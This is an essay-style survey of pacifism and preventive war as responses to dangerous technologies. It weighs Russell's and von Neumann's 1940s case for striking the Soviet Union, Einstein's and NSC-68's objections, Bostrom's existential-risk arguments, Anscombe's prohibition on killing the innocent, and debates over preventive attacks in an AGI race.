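# Pacifism and Preventive War as Responses to Dangerous New Technologies

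## What pacifism and preventive war claim

Pacifism and preventive war are opposed answers to the question of what a government should do when a rival state is building something that could one day kill millions of people. The rival has attacked nobody and may never do so, but talks have failed or look too slow, and only force can stop the work now. Striking will certainly kill people to avert a harm that may never come, while waiting may leave the government facing an enemy it can neither defeat nor defend against. This problem became familiar with nuclear weapons after 1945, and people now make similar arguments about biological weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

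### Preventive war and its neighbours

A preventive war is one that a state starts when no attack is imminent, to keep a rival from gaining a capability that may be dangerous later. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". Leaders expect their state to weaken relative to the rival, and they fear it will then face a poorer bargaining position, growing demands, and perhaps a war on worse terms. Any current dispute, such as one over a border or a treaty, is secondary to this shift in power.

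A state starts a preemptive war because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. It does not want war, but it wants the advantage of striking first. In a preventive war, the state could have peace for now but chooses to fight because it expects to fight later under worse conditions.

A preventive war is different from a first strike, though people often use the term for any first strike. Striking an army that is about to cross the border is preemption, and a preventive war can begin without a first strike. On the account that Levy follows, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, because a government that provokes its enemy into moving first can shift the blame. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American research organisation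 RAND, the political scientist Karl Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not.

Deterrence tries to change a rival's decisions without destroying its factories. One state threatens retaliation or makes an attack look hopeless, and if this succeeds, nobody fires. Sabotage does damage the programme, but covertly or below the level of open war, through means such as malware, tampered parts or a laboratory fire. Mueller includes sabotage, cyberattack and assassination in his deliberately broad category of "preventive attack". Levy treats covert action as an alternative to preventive war, a term he reserves for open military force. Levy's usage suits a moral argument better, because bombing a city kills far more people than corrupting a control program. The distinction is not secure, though, because a limited strike can grow into all-out war if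 the target fights back, as Levy also points out.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a recent proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, straddles these categories. States would threaten preventive sabotage to deter any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI, and would carry it out if deterrence failed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe MAIM as an analogue of nuclear mutual assured destruction. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* goes further and contrasts its own proposal of mutual restraint with "threats of preventive war".

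Preventive war differs from law enforcement, although police who raid a bomb-maker's flat also act before anyone has died. The police enforce a law that binds both sides, a court can release the suspect, and the raid does not normally kill the neighbours. War between states lacks most of these safeguards. The philosopher Cheyney Ryan (2023), in *Why Pacifism Now?*, objects to the whole comparison between war and policing, arguing that states resemble persons only in the most abstract sense.

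### Kinds of pacifism

Absolute pacifism is the view that war is always wrong, whatever the consequences of refusing to fight. Andrew Fiala's *Pacifism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Michael Allen Fox as a recent example. Fox admits that his position rules out even military action to protect people from acute and systematic human-rights violations. Some absolute pacifists also renounce personal self-defence, while others accept it and reject only the organised, political violence of war.

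Contingent pacifism is the view that a war could be just in principle but that actual modern wars almost never are. Some contingent pacifists argue that war usually does more harm than good. Others appeal to just war theory, the traditional body of rules on when and how states may fight. They argue that modern wars break those rules because aerial bombing hits soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Still others argue that officials have manipulated information to win support for war so often that citizens have no good reason to believe them. This last argument applies especially to preventive war, because the case for it usually depends on secret intelligence about a weapon that does not exist yet.

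Opposing one war does not make someone a pacifist of either kind. Fiala (2014), in *Contingent Pacifism and Contingently Pacifist Conclusions*, reserves the name for people who think the current system of war makes just wars unlikely, although his encyclopedia entry uses it more loosely. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros is stricter in *On Pacifism* (Blog of the APA, 2026). He wants contingent pacifists to show that nonviolence is right across a very wide range of cases and for the foreseeable future, and he doubts that anyone can. He asks whether anyone could be confident that violence will never be right to keep a terrorist organisation from acquiring a nuclear weapon. This is a good test of the doctrine, but violence is easier to justify here than in a preventive war against another state, because a terrorist group has usually killed already and does not govern a country full of bystanders.

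Nuclear pacifism is the view that nuclear war can never be right, even if other wars can. Some nuclear pacifists also reject nuclear deterrence. David Cortright, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, calls his position "realistic pacifism", which rules out nuclear war absolutely but is conditional and pragmatic about other conflicts. A nuclear pacifist must reject a nuclear attack on a rival's weapons programme, but could consistently support a conventional raid on one of its reactors.

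"Peace at all costs" describes only the absolute view. A person who holds it must let the rival finish the weapon. If the rival then demands territory or obedience, or keeps the technology as a monopoly, that person must accept defeat or foreign rule rather than fight. In the worst case, this means permanent tyranny. Leo Tolstoy came close to embracing this consequence when he wrote that submissive endurance was the only deliverance from violence. Most pacifists say they do not want a peace that amounts to slavery.

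Pacifists also deny that refusing war means doing nothing. Ryan understands pacifism as war abolitionism, a campaign to dismantle the institutions that produce wars, with nonviolent politics as its practical side. Gandhi and Martin Luther King confronted armed opponents for years without violence. A pacifist can oppose a weapons programme by refusing to work on it, refusing military service or withholding taxes. A pacifist government could offer transparency or technology-sharing agreements, which Mueller groups under "reassure and reward" in his list of ways to avert an attack.

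Still, pacifists who resist actively are committed to losing if their resistance fails. The historian Martin Ceadel put this harshly, saying that the pacifist would think it better to submit to butchery and enslavement than to fight even a costless and successful war. Ryan calls this a trivialisation and replies that nobody would dismiss opponents of sex trafficking by imagining a version of it that harms no one and saves the human race. He is right that pacifists argue from wars as they are, and Ceadel's example does not apply to contingent pacifists at all. But someone who says war is "always wrong, whatever follows" has accepted the extreme case along with the ordinary ones. A technology that could destroy a civilisation makes the disastrous result of not fighting less fanciful, but it does not make the war costless.

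### Four features of dangerous technologies

Most military inventions give no one a serious reason for preventive war. Four features make the choice sharper.

Waiting usually lets a government learn from events and correct its course, but it can't correct harm that is irreversible. Levy finds that leaders are more likely to consider preventive war when they expect a shift in power to be permanent. Britain in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and he regards this as the critical factor behind appeasement. But deaths in a preventive war are irreversible too. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to stop a technology, but it doesn't settle whether to do so by bombing.

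A state has fewer alternatives to force when it has only a short window in which force could still stop a threat with bearable losses. Levy argues that when power shifts fast, the declining state has less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation, and a military response becomes more likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, applies the point to AI. If AI stays a roughly normal technology, that helps stability. If AI systems become able to improve themselves and so change the military balance very quickly, preventive attacks become more likely.

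Because defence against the weapon is weak, a state cannot let a rival build it and then protect itself. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains that nuclear weapons can reach an enemy's population without first defeating its army. A state has no reliable defence against a rival with a secure second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and hit back, and no reliable way to destroy that force first. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. The window for using force therefore closes at a fairly definite point, when the rival's arsenal can survive an attack.

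Peaceful uses can also hide dangerous ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, contrast nuclear technology, which occupies a narrow niche and needs visible infrastructure, with AI, whose civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. Inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets to tell AI's uses apart. This is a problem for both pacifists and advocates of preventive war, because agreements are hard to trust without inspection and attackers without good information do not know what to hit.

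| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Mass death within hours; a secure arsenal is very hard to take away | Potentially vast if a pathogen spreads by itself; experts disagree on whether anyone could design one | Disputed: some expect lasting dominance for the first state to build AGI, others little leverage over nuclear powers |
| Short window | Closes when the arsenal can survive a first strike | No clear threshold; small groups may matter as much as states | Long if AI develops like a normal technology, perhaps very short if systems improve themselves |
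| Weak defence | No reliable defence against a secure force | Vaccines and antidotes may help; attackers risk infecting their own people | Unsettled: AI may strengthen both attack and defence in cyberspace |
| Peaceful uses that hide dangerous ones | Limited: sites are comparatively visible | Severe: open research brings large benefits and monitoring is hard | Severe: civilian and military systems often look alike |

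The case for preventive war fits nuclear weapons best, because the danger is plain and the targets are buildings that satellites can find. It fits biological weapons badly. Fearon worries less about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents, and a war against a government would not remove those dangers. For AI, nearly every part of the case is uncertain, and Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the technology will matter more than the facts. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is relatively more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one, which would make the leader in the race the more likely attacker.

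### From "never" to "whenever expected harm falls"

The positions can be ordered by how much they require to justify a war. At one end are Tolstoy and Fox, who held that war is never justified. At the other end is the rule that a state may attack whenever doing so lowers expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, the rival's innocence so far and the distance of the threat matter only if they change the probabilities.

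Most thinkers cited in the debate hold positions somewhere between pacifism and preventive war. King called his pacifism realistic and the lesser evil in the circumstances. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison compromised his pacifism to support the Civil War against slavery. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell both considered themselves pacifists but supported the war against Nazi Germany. Russell held that very few wars are worth fighting, though as Perkins shows in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, he publicly supported a form of preventive war soon after 1945. Tadros proposes "necessitism", which holds that violence is permissible only when nothing else would achieve the same end, and that people should be strongly disposed to doubt anyone who says that violence has become necessary. Just war theorists also require necessity, but they disagree about how near a threat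 must be.

A person's place on this scale does not predict how many wars they would support. Someone who reasons purely from expected harm may oppose nearly all wars because they have concluded that wars tend to make things worse, while a necessitist who trusts the intelligence services could support more.

### Safer and permissible

That gap exists because the debate conflates two questions. The first is which policy is safer, meaning whether attacking the programme leaves fewer people dead in the long run than leaving it alone. The second is which policy is permissible, meaning whether a state may kill these particular people, most of whom have threatened nobody, to prevent more deaths later.

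Bismarck's remark that preventive war is like suicide for fear of death is about whether such wars make the attacker safer. So is the evidence that the political scientist Scott Silverstone described in the Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019). He said that in the vast majority of historical cases, the attacker deepened the rivalry and left the victim wanting revenge, which created the greater danger the attacker had hoped to escape. If he is right, states have a strong reason not to strike, but his evidence would not show that a successful strike was wrong. Fox's argument is about whether preventive war is permissible, so a successful strike would not refute it.

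Whether a preventive war reduces danger and whether it is morally justified are separate questions. Bombing a laboratory in the middle of a city might lower the risk to the world but wrong the families living next door, while a raid on an isolated site might wrong nobody but start a war that kills more people than the weapon would have. Evidence that preventive wars backfire also undermines the moral case for them, because a war that does not reduce the danger cannot be a necessary means of reducing it. But showing that a war would make the world safer does not settle whether its victims had a right not to be killed. Historical evidence can therefore do much to change the mind of a contingent pacifist or a necessitist, but an absolute pacifist could be persuaded only by an argument about the ethics of killing.

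## The argument for war before a rival gets the weapon

Between 1945 and 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell made the fullest early case for forcing a showdown with a rival before it could build nuclear weapons. He had opposed the First World War and still called himself a pacifist of a kind. He was unusually frank about the harm his policy might do.

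### Russell's case, 1945–1948

Three days after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Russell (1945) argued in *The Atomic Bomb* that the American monopoly would be short, because the Soviet Union and the British Empire would soon set to work on their own bombs. If both sides used them in the next war, he expected every large city to disappear and the survivors to live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages, so he concluded that either war or civilisation had to end. He would have preferred an international authority that owned every atomic bomb and controlled all uranium, but he thought neither Washington nor Moscow would agree to one. As a second best, he thought the United States could use its temporary superiority to disarm every country that refused a close military alliance with it. This might take one or two wars, which he said would be brief. He feared that American respect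 for international justice would rule the plan out.

In October 1945 Russell set conditions for such a war, which Perkins reconstructs from a magazine article. A world government could fight a state that refused to join and could not be persuaded. The government had to be democratic, aim for a system in which wars were less likely, and be able to win without completely exhausting itself. Russell later interpreted the last condition very loosely.

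In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international agency to control atomic energy, with inspections and no national veto. *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz, 2000) explains that Russell saw the plan as a first step towards world government, while Soviet leaders saw it as an American ploy to undermine their sovereignty. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and Russell's position hardened. In a 1947 pamphlet he set out ten numbered propositions, which he compared to a mathematical demonstration. He argued that humanity could not survive for long if great wars continued, and that only a single government with a monopoly of the worst weapons could prevent them. If diplomatic pressure on Russia failed, he thought, war was inevitable and would be less destructive if it came soon.

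Russell had trouble publishing these ideas in the United States. In a note to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell (1946) wrote that five American periodicals had turned down the article he was offering. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that another world war with atomic bombs would probably end all human, animal and vegetable life, according to NZPA's news agency report *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*. The writer Harold Nicolson, who was in the audience, recalled in *Marginal Comment* (1947) that Russell proposed that the "good nations" form a federation and then tell the others to join or face force, which shocked some of the liberals present.

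Russell (1948) put the case most starkly in a private letter to Walter Marseille, a Berkeley psychiatrist who had proposed compulsory inspection of the Soviet Union. Russell agreed with Marseille's assumptions, but conversations with professional strategists had made him less hurried. They had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could yet stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover, and that in a few years the West would be in a better position and Russia would still have no atomic bombs.

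Russell then described what a war in 1948 would mean. Soviet forces would send almost the whole educated population of Western Europe to labour camps, where most would die. The first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia itself would be out of reach. Soviet forces could destroy every big town in England without atomic bombs. America would win in the end, but Western Europe would be "lost to civilization for centuries". Russell went on, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." He thought the West would benefit immensely if it could wait until it was able to hold its lines in Germany and Italy, and he did not expect the Russians to yield without war. Scholars still argue over whether he advocated war or only the threat of it, but he had clearly decided to accept losses on this scale if a threat failed.

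### The premises

Without its 1940s details, the argument runs as follows.

1. The rival will get the weapon unless someone stops it.
2. Once several hostile powers have it, a catastrophic war or the subjugation of one side becomes likely.
3. A war fought before the rival has the weapon would be far less destructive than a war fought afterwards.
4. No peaceful means will remove the danger in time.
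5. So war now, or an ultimatum backed by a real readiness for war, is the lesser evil.

The argument for fighting early does not require Russell's claim that a later war was inevitable. Suppose an early war would kill *N* people and a later one *M*. Let *p* be the probability of the later war if nobody acts, and *s* the probability that the early war removes the danger for good. Waiting then results in *pM* expected deaths, and fighting now results in *N* + (1 − *s*)*pM*. Fighting now results in fewer expected deaths only if *N* is less than *s* × *p* × *M*. If the early war would kill 50 million people and the later one a billion, *s* × *p* has to exceed 5 per cent. A one-in-ten chance of the later war is enough, provided the early war has a better than even chance of ending the danger permanently. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the argument is hard to dismiss when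 the later war threatens civilisation. The argument is stronger still if the rival might yield to an ultimatum without a fight.

The sum also shows that the list is missing a premise. Someone has to keep the weapon out of everyone's hands after the early war. Otherwise, *s* is small and the war has only delayed the problem. Russell proposed that a world government do this. He expected Britain to build a bomb too, so defeating the Soviet Union could not have been enough by itself.

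### Von Neumann's version

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had worked on the atomic bomb, is the usual example of someone who wanted to attack the Soviet Union without first issuing an ultimatum. People quote him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" and adding that if the proposal was today at five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

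This remark is famous but weakly sourced. American Heritage's notice of the book *Prisoner's Dilemma* places the quotation in *Life* magazine in 1950. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (Blitz 2002) traces it through two later books to *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair 1957), a tribute that *Life* published in February 1957, just after von Neumann died. Von Neumann probably made the remark around 1950, and the journalist Clay Blair printed it seven years later, when von Neumann could no longer confirm it or say whether he had been joking. Blair also attributed to him an argument close to Russell's, that world government was inevitable but could not come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. The remark is therefore decent evidence that von Neumann favoured preventive war, though not a reliable record of his exact words.

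A quotation attributed to Russell presents a similar problem. *Time* magazine quoted him as saying that the West must either fight Russia before it got the bomb or lie down and be governed. Blitz traces that wording to a newspaper report that Russell repudiated.

"Why not today?" follows only if the attacker gains nothing by waiting. If the enemy grows more dangerous every hour and the attacker's side does not improve, the best time to attack is always now. But the strategists had told Russell that the West was also getting stronger, so he could accept the case for war and still want to wait. Blitz adds that the Soviet Union could have done nothing to satisfy von Neumann's version, whereas Russell's conditions gave it a way to avoid war.

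### The rival's bomb and the rival's intentions

Russell was right that the Soviet Union would get the bomb, but his advisers were badly wrong about when. It tested one on 29 August 1949, less than sixteen months after he wrote to Marseille. American officials also had trouble predicting the date. The error matters because Russell wanted to wait until the West could defend Europe. If Western governments had followed that advice, their enemy might have had atomic bombs by the time they were ready, and they would have fought the war they had meant to avoid.

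A single Soviet test did not end the American advantage at once, because the Soviets still had to build an arsenal. *Time*'s *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for war while some of that advantage remained. It argued that America would go on making more bombs than Russia, but that its lead would matter less and less, since 500 bombs could be as decisive as 50,000. Most military men thought the Russians might soon have a couple of hundred, enough to destroy the centres of American industry. This is a good argument that the American advantage was disappearing, but it does not show that the West could ever have used it without heavy losses. In 1948 the West could not protect Europe, and by the time it could, the Soviets had bombs too.

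The second premise depends on what the rival wants. Russell drew heavily on the 1930s. In a letter of September 1945, which Blitz quotes, he wrote that Stalin had inherited Hitler's ambition for world dictatorship, and in 1947 he told Albert Einstein that he had been wrong to favour appeasement before 1939 and did not want to repeat the mistake. The American diplomat George Kennan thought the Soviet leaders were hostile but had no ideological reason to hurry, since they believed that communism would win in the end. The Pentagon-hosted study *Historical Trends on Preemption* treats this contrast between Stalin and Hitler as one reason preventive war was never seriously considered in the United States.

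Kennan's view seems to have been the better one. Russell hardly engaged with it, and he was oddly casual about Soviet motives. When Einstein objected to the suggestion that Moscow planned aggression, Russell answered that he had really implied that Russia expected to fight a *defensive* war, and that "the line of action is the same in either case". But it is not the same, because a government that arms out of fear may respond to reassurance, and an ultimatum will tend to confirm its fears.

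By 1947 Nicolson had come to a similar conclusion about his own earlier ideas. Fifteen years before, he had written a novel to prove that an atomic monopoly in peaceful hands would bring universal peace. He now thought he had made two mistakes. The first was to overlook that fear, as well as greed, causes wars, and that a monopoly of the bomb frightens people more than anything before it. The second was to overlook that a peaceful power would have scruples about using the weapon, so other countries might not believe its threats.

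### What an early war would have cost

In 1945 Russell expected early wars to be brief and to end in decisive American victories, but in 1948 he expected an early war to mean the loss of Western Europe for centuries. Such a war seems unlikely to meet his own condition that the struggle must not be completely exhausting. He still thought it would be far less destructive than a later war in which both sides had atomic bombs, and he may have been right, but by his own estimate even the early war would now destroy most of the civilisation he was trying to save.

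Military studies from the time support the gloomier estimate. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes a series of American plans that relied on a quick atomic air offensive against Soviet industry while Soviet troops advanced through Europe. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, released the Harmon Report, an analysis of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. It concluded that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without appreciably weakening the public's will, and might even unite the population and make it more willing to fight. Bombing was still the only way to do serious damage fast, according to the report. This gave planners a reason to strike early if war was coming anyway, though the findings did not suggest that the war would be short.

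So the third premise was probably true as a comparison, but the harm from the early war (*N* in the sum above) was enormous and nearly certain, while the later war might never happen. Russell could ignore this difference only because he treated the later war as inevitable.

### Einstein's alternative

Einstein was the most important critic of the fourth premise, because he shared so much of Russell's outlook. Both wanted a world government with military power, and both allowed exceptions to their pacifism. In November 1947 Einstein sent Russell comments on an article, and Blitz prints the comments beside Russell's text.

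Einstein considered the Baruch plan sensible, but he understood why Moscow had refused it. The plan made its demands on the Soviet Union at once, while the United States would decide when to hand over its bombs and methods. Soviet leaders also feared that so many Western inspectors would threaten the country's internal balance. Einstein warned that describing the refusal as preparation for aggression would increase the danger of a preventive war, which was already on many Americans' minds. He suggested appealing to Russia's self-interest instead of putting "pressure" on it.

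Russell replied that he would welcome any amendment that left the scheme effective, but that inspection was essential. He thought conciliation useless and saw only a slender hope for peace, which lay "in frightening Russia". He declined to contribute to Einstein's campaign with other atomic scientists.

Einstein had published his own proposal in the *Atlantic Monthly* that month. He wanted to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it refused, to build one without it while always aiming for it to join eventually. Blitz objects that this postponed the hardest problem, and that states had accepted limits on their sovereignty in the twentieth century only after major wars. This is a fair objection to the plan as a route to world government, but a much weaker one to the plan as a way to avoid war, since an organisation that stays open to new members can survive for decades without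 achieving its final aim.

Russell had considered something similar. Perkins notes that the October 1945 article also sketched a defensive alliance in which the United States would keep its bombs and protect any country that agreed not to build its own. Russell thought this would be less effective than world government but could still make world wars less likely. In an April 1948 article he ranked the possible futures from best to worst: a stable division of the world into two zones, a quick American victory, a Russian victory, and a drawn war, which could lead to another war. He considered coexistence the best outcome and rejected it because he thought it improbable, so a modest error about that probability was enough to defeat the fourth premise.

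Einstein and Russell also disagreed about which enemies justify war. In letters of 1953 to a Japanese pacifist, Einstein, with Nazi genocide in mind, allowed force only against an enemy who "pursues the destruction of life as an end in itself". According to Blitz, Russell had a lower threshold and would fight an opponent determined to destroy modern civilisation by eliminating its educated class. Einstein's rule would have prohibited a war in 1948. One weakness of the rule is that it depends only on the enemy's aims, while a weapon can destroy a civilisation even if nobody who builds it wants to.

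### The American government's answer

Russell's argument had supporters in the American government. Gentile shows that the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini wanted the country to revise its traditional idea of aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy inflicted significant damage. The Joint Chiefs bracketed those paragraphs for President Harry Truman's attention when they sent the report to the White House. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, had gone further in a report on the bombing of Japan. He argued that an enemy that builds a force intended to destroy America has committed an act of war, so destroying that force first is defence. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended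 preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the Air Force relieved him of his post.

By then the government had rejected preventive war in writing. NSC-68, a National Security Council paper of April 1950 that became the basis of American Cold War strategy, argued that an unprovoked attack on the Soviet Union would be repugnant to many Americans, and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". Many Americans would doubt that the war was just, and such doubts would be even more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation. After the war, the victors would struggle to build a satisfactory international order and would be little closer to winning the ideological conflict.

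None of these objections depends on trusting Stalin. The last two concern the missing premise about what comes after victory, and they are the most damaging to Russell, who wanted the war because it would produce a world government. A government that came to power by sacrificing Western Europe would have had trouble finding willing citizens there. Nicolson, who was in the audience, had seen this problem. No tribunal could decide which nations were good and which were bad, so the question came down to "we" and "they".

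NSC-68 came after the Soviet test, when preventive war was easier to reject because the rival already had the bomb. But the government had not chosen war during the American nuclear monopoly either. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", and Dwight Eisenhower told reporters in August 1954 that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. By 2002, however, Blitz notes that the George W. Bush administration's National Security Strategy claimed a right to act even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. The administration used the word "preemptive", but war against a threat that distant is preventive.

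### The forecasts and what happened

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The great nuclear war that Russell called inevitable has not happened in the more than 77 years since the Soviet test. Western Europe did not fall under Soviet rule. The Soviet Union eventually gave up communism, which Russell had considered highly improbable.

This does refute some of what he claimed. Diplomatic pressure could fail without leading to war, and two hostile nuclear powers could divide the world between them for forty years. The experience also shows that waiting gives the rival time to change, a benefit his argument left out. A state that can put off a catastrophe year by year does not have to solve the whole problem before its rival gets the weapon.

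Seventy-seven years without nuclear war don't show that the risk was low. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of nuclear war was the same every year. If it was 10 per cent, the chance of getting through 77 years would be about one in 3,000, so a risk that high is very hard to believe. With a yearly risk of 3 per cent, the chance would be a little under one in ten. With 1 per cent, it would be 46 per cent, so the long peace is compatible with a risk that made war more likely than not over the period. Also, if Russell's worst forecast had come true, nobody would be alive to notice, so survivors should be careful about treating their survival as ordinary evidence of safety.

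A cumulative risk of even 10 or 20 per cent could satisfy the inequality above, if an early war had done fairly little harm and had ended the danger for good. A defender of Russell can still say that the world took a terrible gamble and won. But Russell's own letter suggests that an early war would have done great harm, and NSC-68 gives good reasons to doubt that it would have settled anything. His case was weak on both points, even given what people knew at the time.

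Russell dropped the policy once both sides had hydrogen bombs, and later campaigned for disarmament. This was consistent with his argument, because its third premise applied only while the rival lacked the weapon. In his autobiography he still maintained that threatening war in 1948 might have prevented some of the evils that followed.

### Bostrom's general version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a version of the argument that does not depend on a particular enemy. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, about dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, recommends staying ready to take "preemptive action" as a last resort. Such action would be preventive as this report uses the term.

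Bostrom's example is a machine that can build almost anything atom by atom. He supposes that the machine makes self-copying devices that could destroy the biosphere much easier to produce than a defence against them. He also supposes that most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have the machine, followed by hate groups and perhaps lone individuals. Someone will eventually release the devices. He hopes most countries would accept temporary controls and monitoring. These countries would press the rest to join their coalition, and would have to use or threaten force if every attempt at persuasion failed.

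Bostrom's version repairs several faults in Russell's. The danger comes from the spread of the technology, so the argument does not depend on guessing one government's intentions. The harm is extinction, which is worse than almost any war. But Bostrom still has to justify attacking a country that has attacked nobody. Like General Anderson, he does this by counting the decision to go ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression in itself. He says the attackers should use no more force than they need to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and that they might owe compensation to the country's people, most of whom bear little or no responsibility.

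The weak point of Bostrom's example is that it stipulates what Russell had to guess. Everyone in it can predict that the devices will come and that defence will fail, and can see that negotiation has been exhausted. Russell thought his own premises were about that secure, but at least two of them were not. The example shows that force could be right if the premises were very probably true, but it leaves open whether any government could recognise such a case.

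Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* moves the emphasis away from war. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, the world cannot reliably solve its hardest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that someone will always be willing to cause destruction. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half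 in world output that lasts over a decade.

One of his black balls is a weapon that gives a large advantage to whichever power strikes first, which creates a situation much like that of 1948. Even governments that would prefer peace are tempted to attack out of fear. The argument for preventive war is then part of the vulnerability, because each side can apply Russell's premises to the other.

The remedies Bostrom considers in 2019 are very effective policing, which could require constant surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. He argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. Even if it is true, he says, the reason it gives for such measures could be outweighed by other reasons. He warns in particular that a state that builds a system of total surveillance risks somebody using it for tyranny,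 even if its builders never intend to.

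## The argument for refusing war even at the price of defeat

Russell and Bostrom both thought that a government could be right to start a war that killed innocent people if it prevented a large enough catastrophe. Some people who would accept defeat rather than go to war hold that killing innocent people on purpose is wrong whatever it prevents. Others think nobody can foresee a war's benefits well enough to justify the deaths. Russell himself argued in the late 1950s that people could recover from conquest but not from human extinction.

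### The argument from principle

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe is the best-known modern defender of the prohibition on killing the innocent. In 1956 she opposed Oxford University's plan to give Harry Truman an honorary degree, because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She was not a pacifist, but the prohibition she defended is the first premise of the strongest pacifist argument from principle.

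1. Intentionally killing innocent people is always wrong, whatever the killing would prevent.
2. Modern war involves intentionally killing innocent people.
3. So no government may fight a modern war, even if refusing means defeat.

Anscombe (1961), in *War and Murder*, defined murder as the deliberate killing of the innocent, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. People in an enemy country are innocent in her sense, even if they are not blameless, unless they are engaged in an objectively unjust proceeding that their opponent has a right to make his concern, most commonly an unjust attack on him. The opponent may then attack them, their supply lines and their arms factories, but not people who grow crops or make clothes, even though the enemy could not carry on without them.

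Anscombe accepted the first premise but thought the second too sweeping. She believed that societies need rulers who can use force against murderers and bandits, and that these rulers must also resist outside enemies. She did not object to striking first. She thought the usual idea of "aggression" was a bad one, because what matters is who is in the right. She praised the British government for violently suppressing the slave trade, and she noted that Israel's 1956 offensive against Egypt involved no plan to target civilians.

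So her principle forbids the kind of preventive war that Russell had in mind, though not all preventive war. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) points out that carrying out his ultimatum meant being ready to do to Moscow and Leningrad what the United States had done to Hiroshima. A raid on an isolated weapons plant would be a harder case for Anscombe. It would depend on whether engineers building an unfinished weapon are liable to attack, meaning that, because of something they have done, attacking them in defence of others would not wrong them.

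An absolute rule against killing the innocent also needs a distinction between what people intend and what they only foresee. Suppose a tyrant will shoot ten hostages unless an officer murders a child. If the officer is as answerable for the foreseen results of refusing as for his own acts, he is a murderer whatever he does, and he can only choose by comparing the number of deaths. The doctrine of double effect is meant to avoid this. It holds that an innocent person's death does not make someone a murderer if the death was neither their aim nor their chosen means, and if they could have avoided it only by doing something absolutely forbidden. Anscombe thought this distinction was essential to Christian ethics.

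She also thought that Catholics had badly abused it. A bomber cannot make the deaths in a burning city accidental by making "a little speech" to himself about what he intends. She knew a Catholic boy whose schoolmaster had told him that the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were only in those cities by accident. She admitted that some cases are borderline but said that obliterating a city is not one of them.

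Double effect makes the prohibition workable but leaves a gap in the pacifist argument. An air force that destroys a munitions plant might not intend to kill people who have nothing to do with the war, even if it foresees that its bombs will kill them. Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, challenges this reading of the munitions case and sees a possible weakness in Anscombe's position. If he is right, the second premise covers far more of modern warfare than she supposed; otherwise, a pacifist needs another objection to the side effects of bombing, such as the number of people killed.

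### Deterrence and Soviet domination

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez applied the prohibition to nuclear deterrence and concluded that deterrence could not be justified. They weren't pacifists either, since they thought the West had a duty to resist the Soviet Union and could use deadly force to do so. Grisez, with Boyle's help, had already set out most of the reasoning in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (1982).

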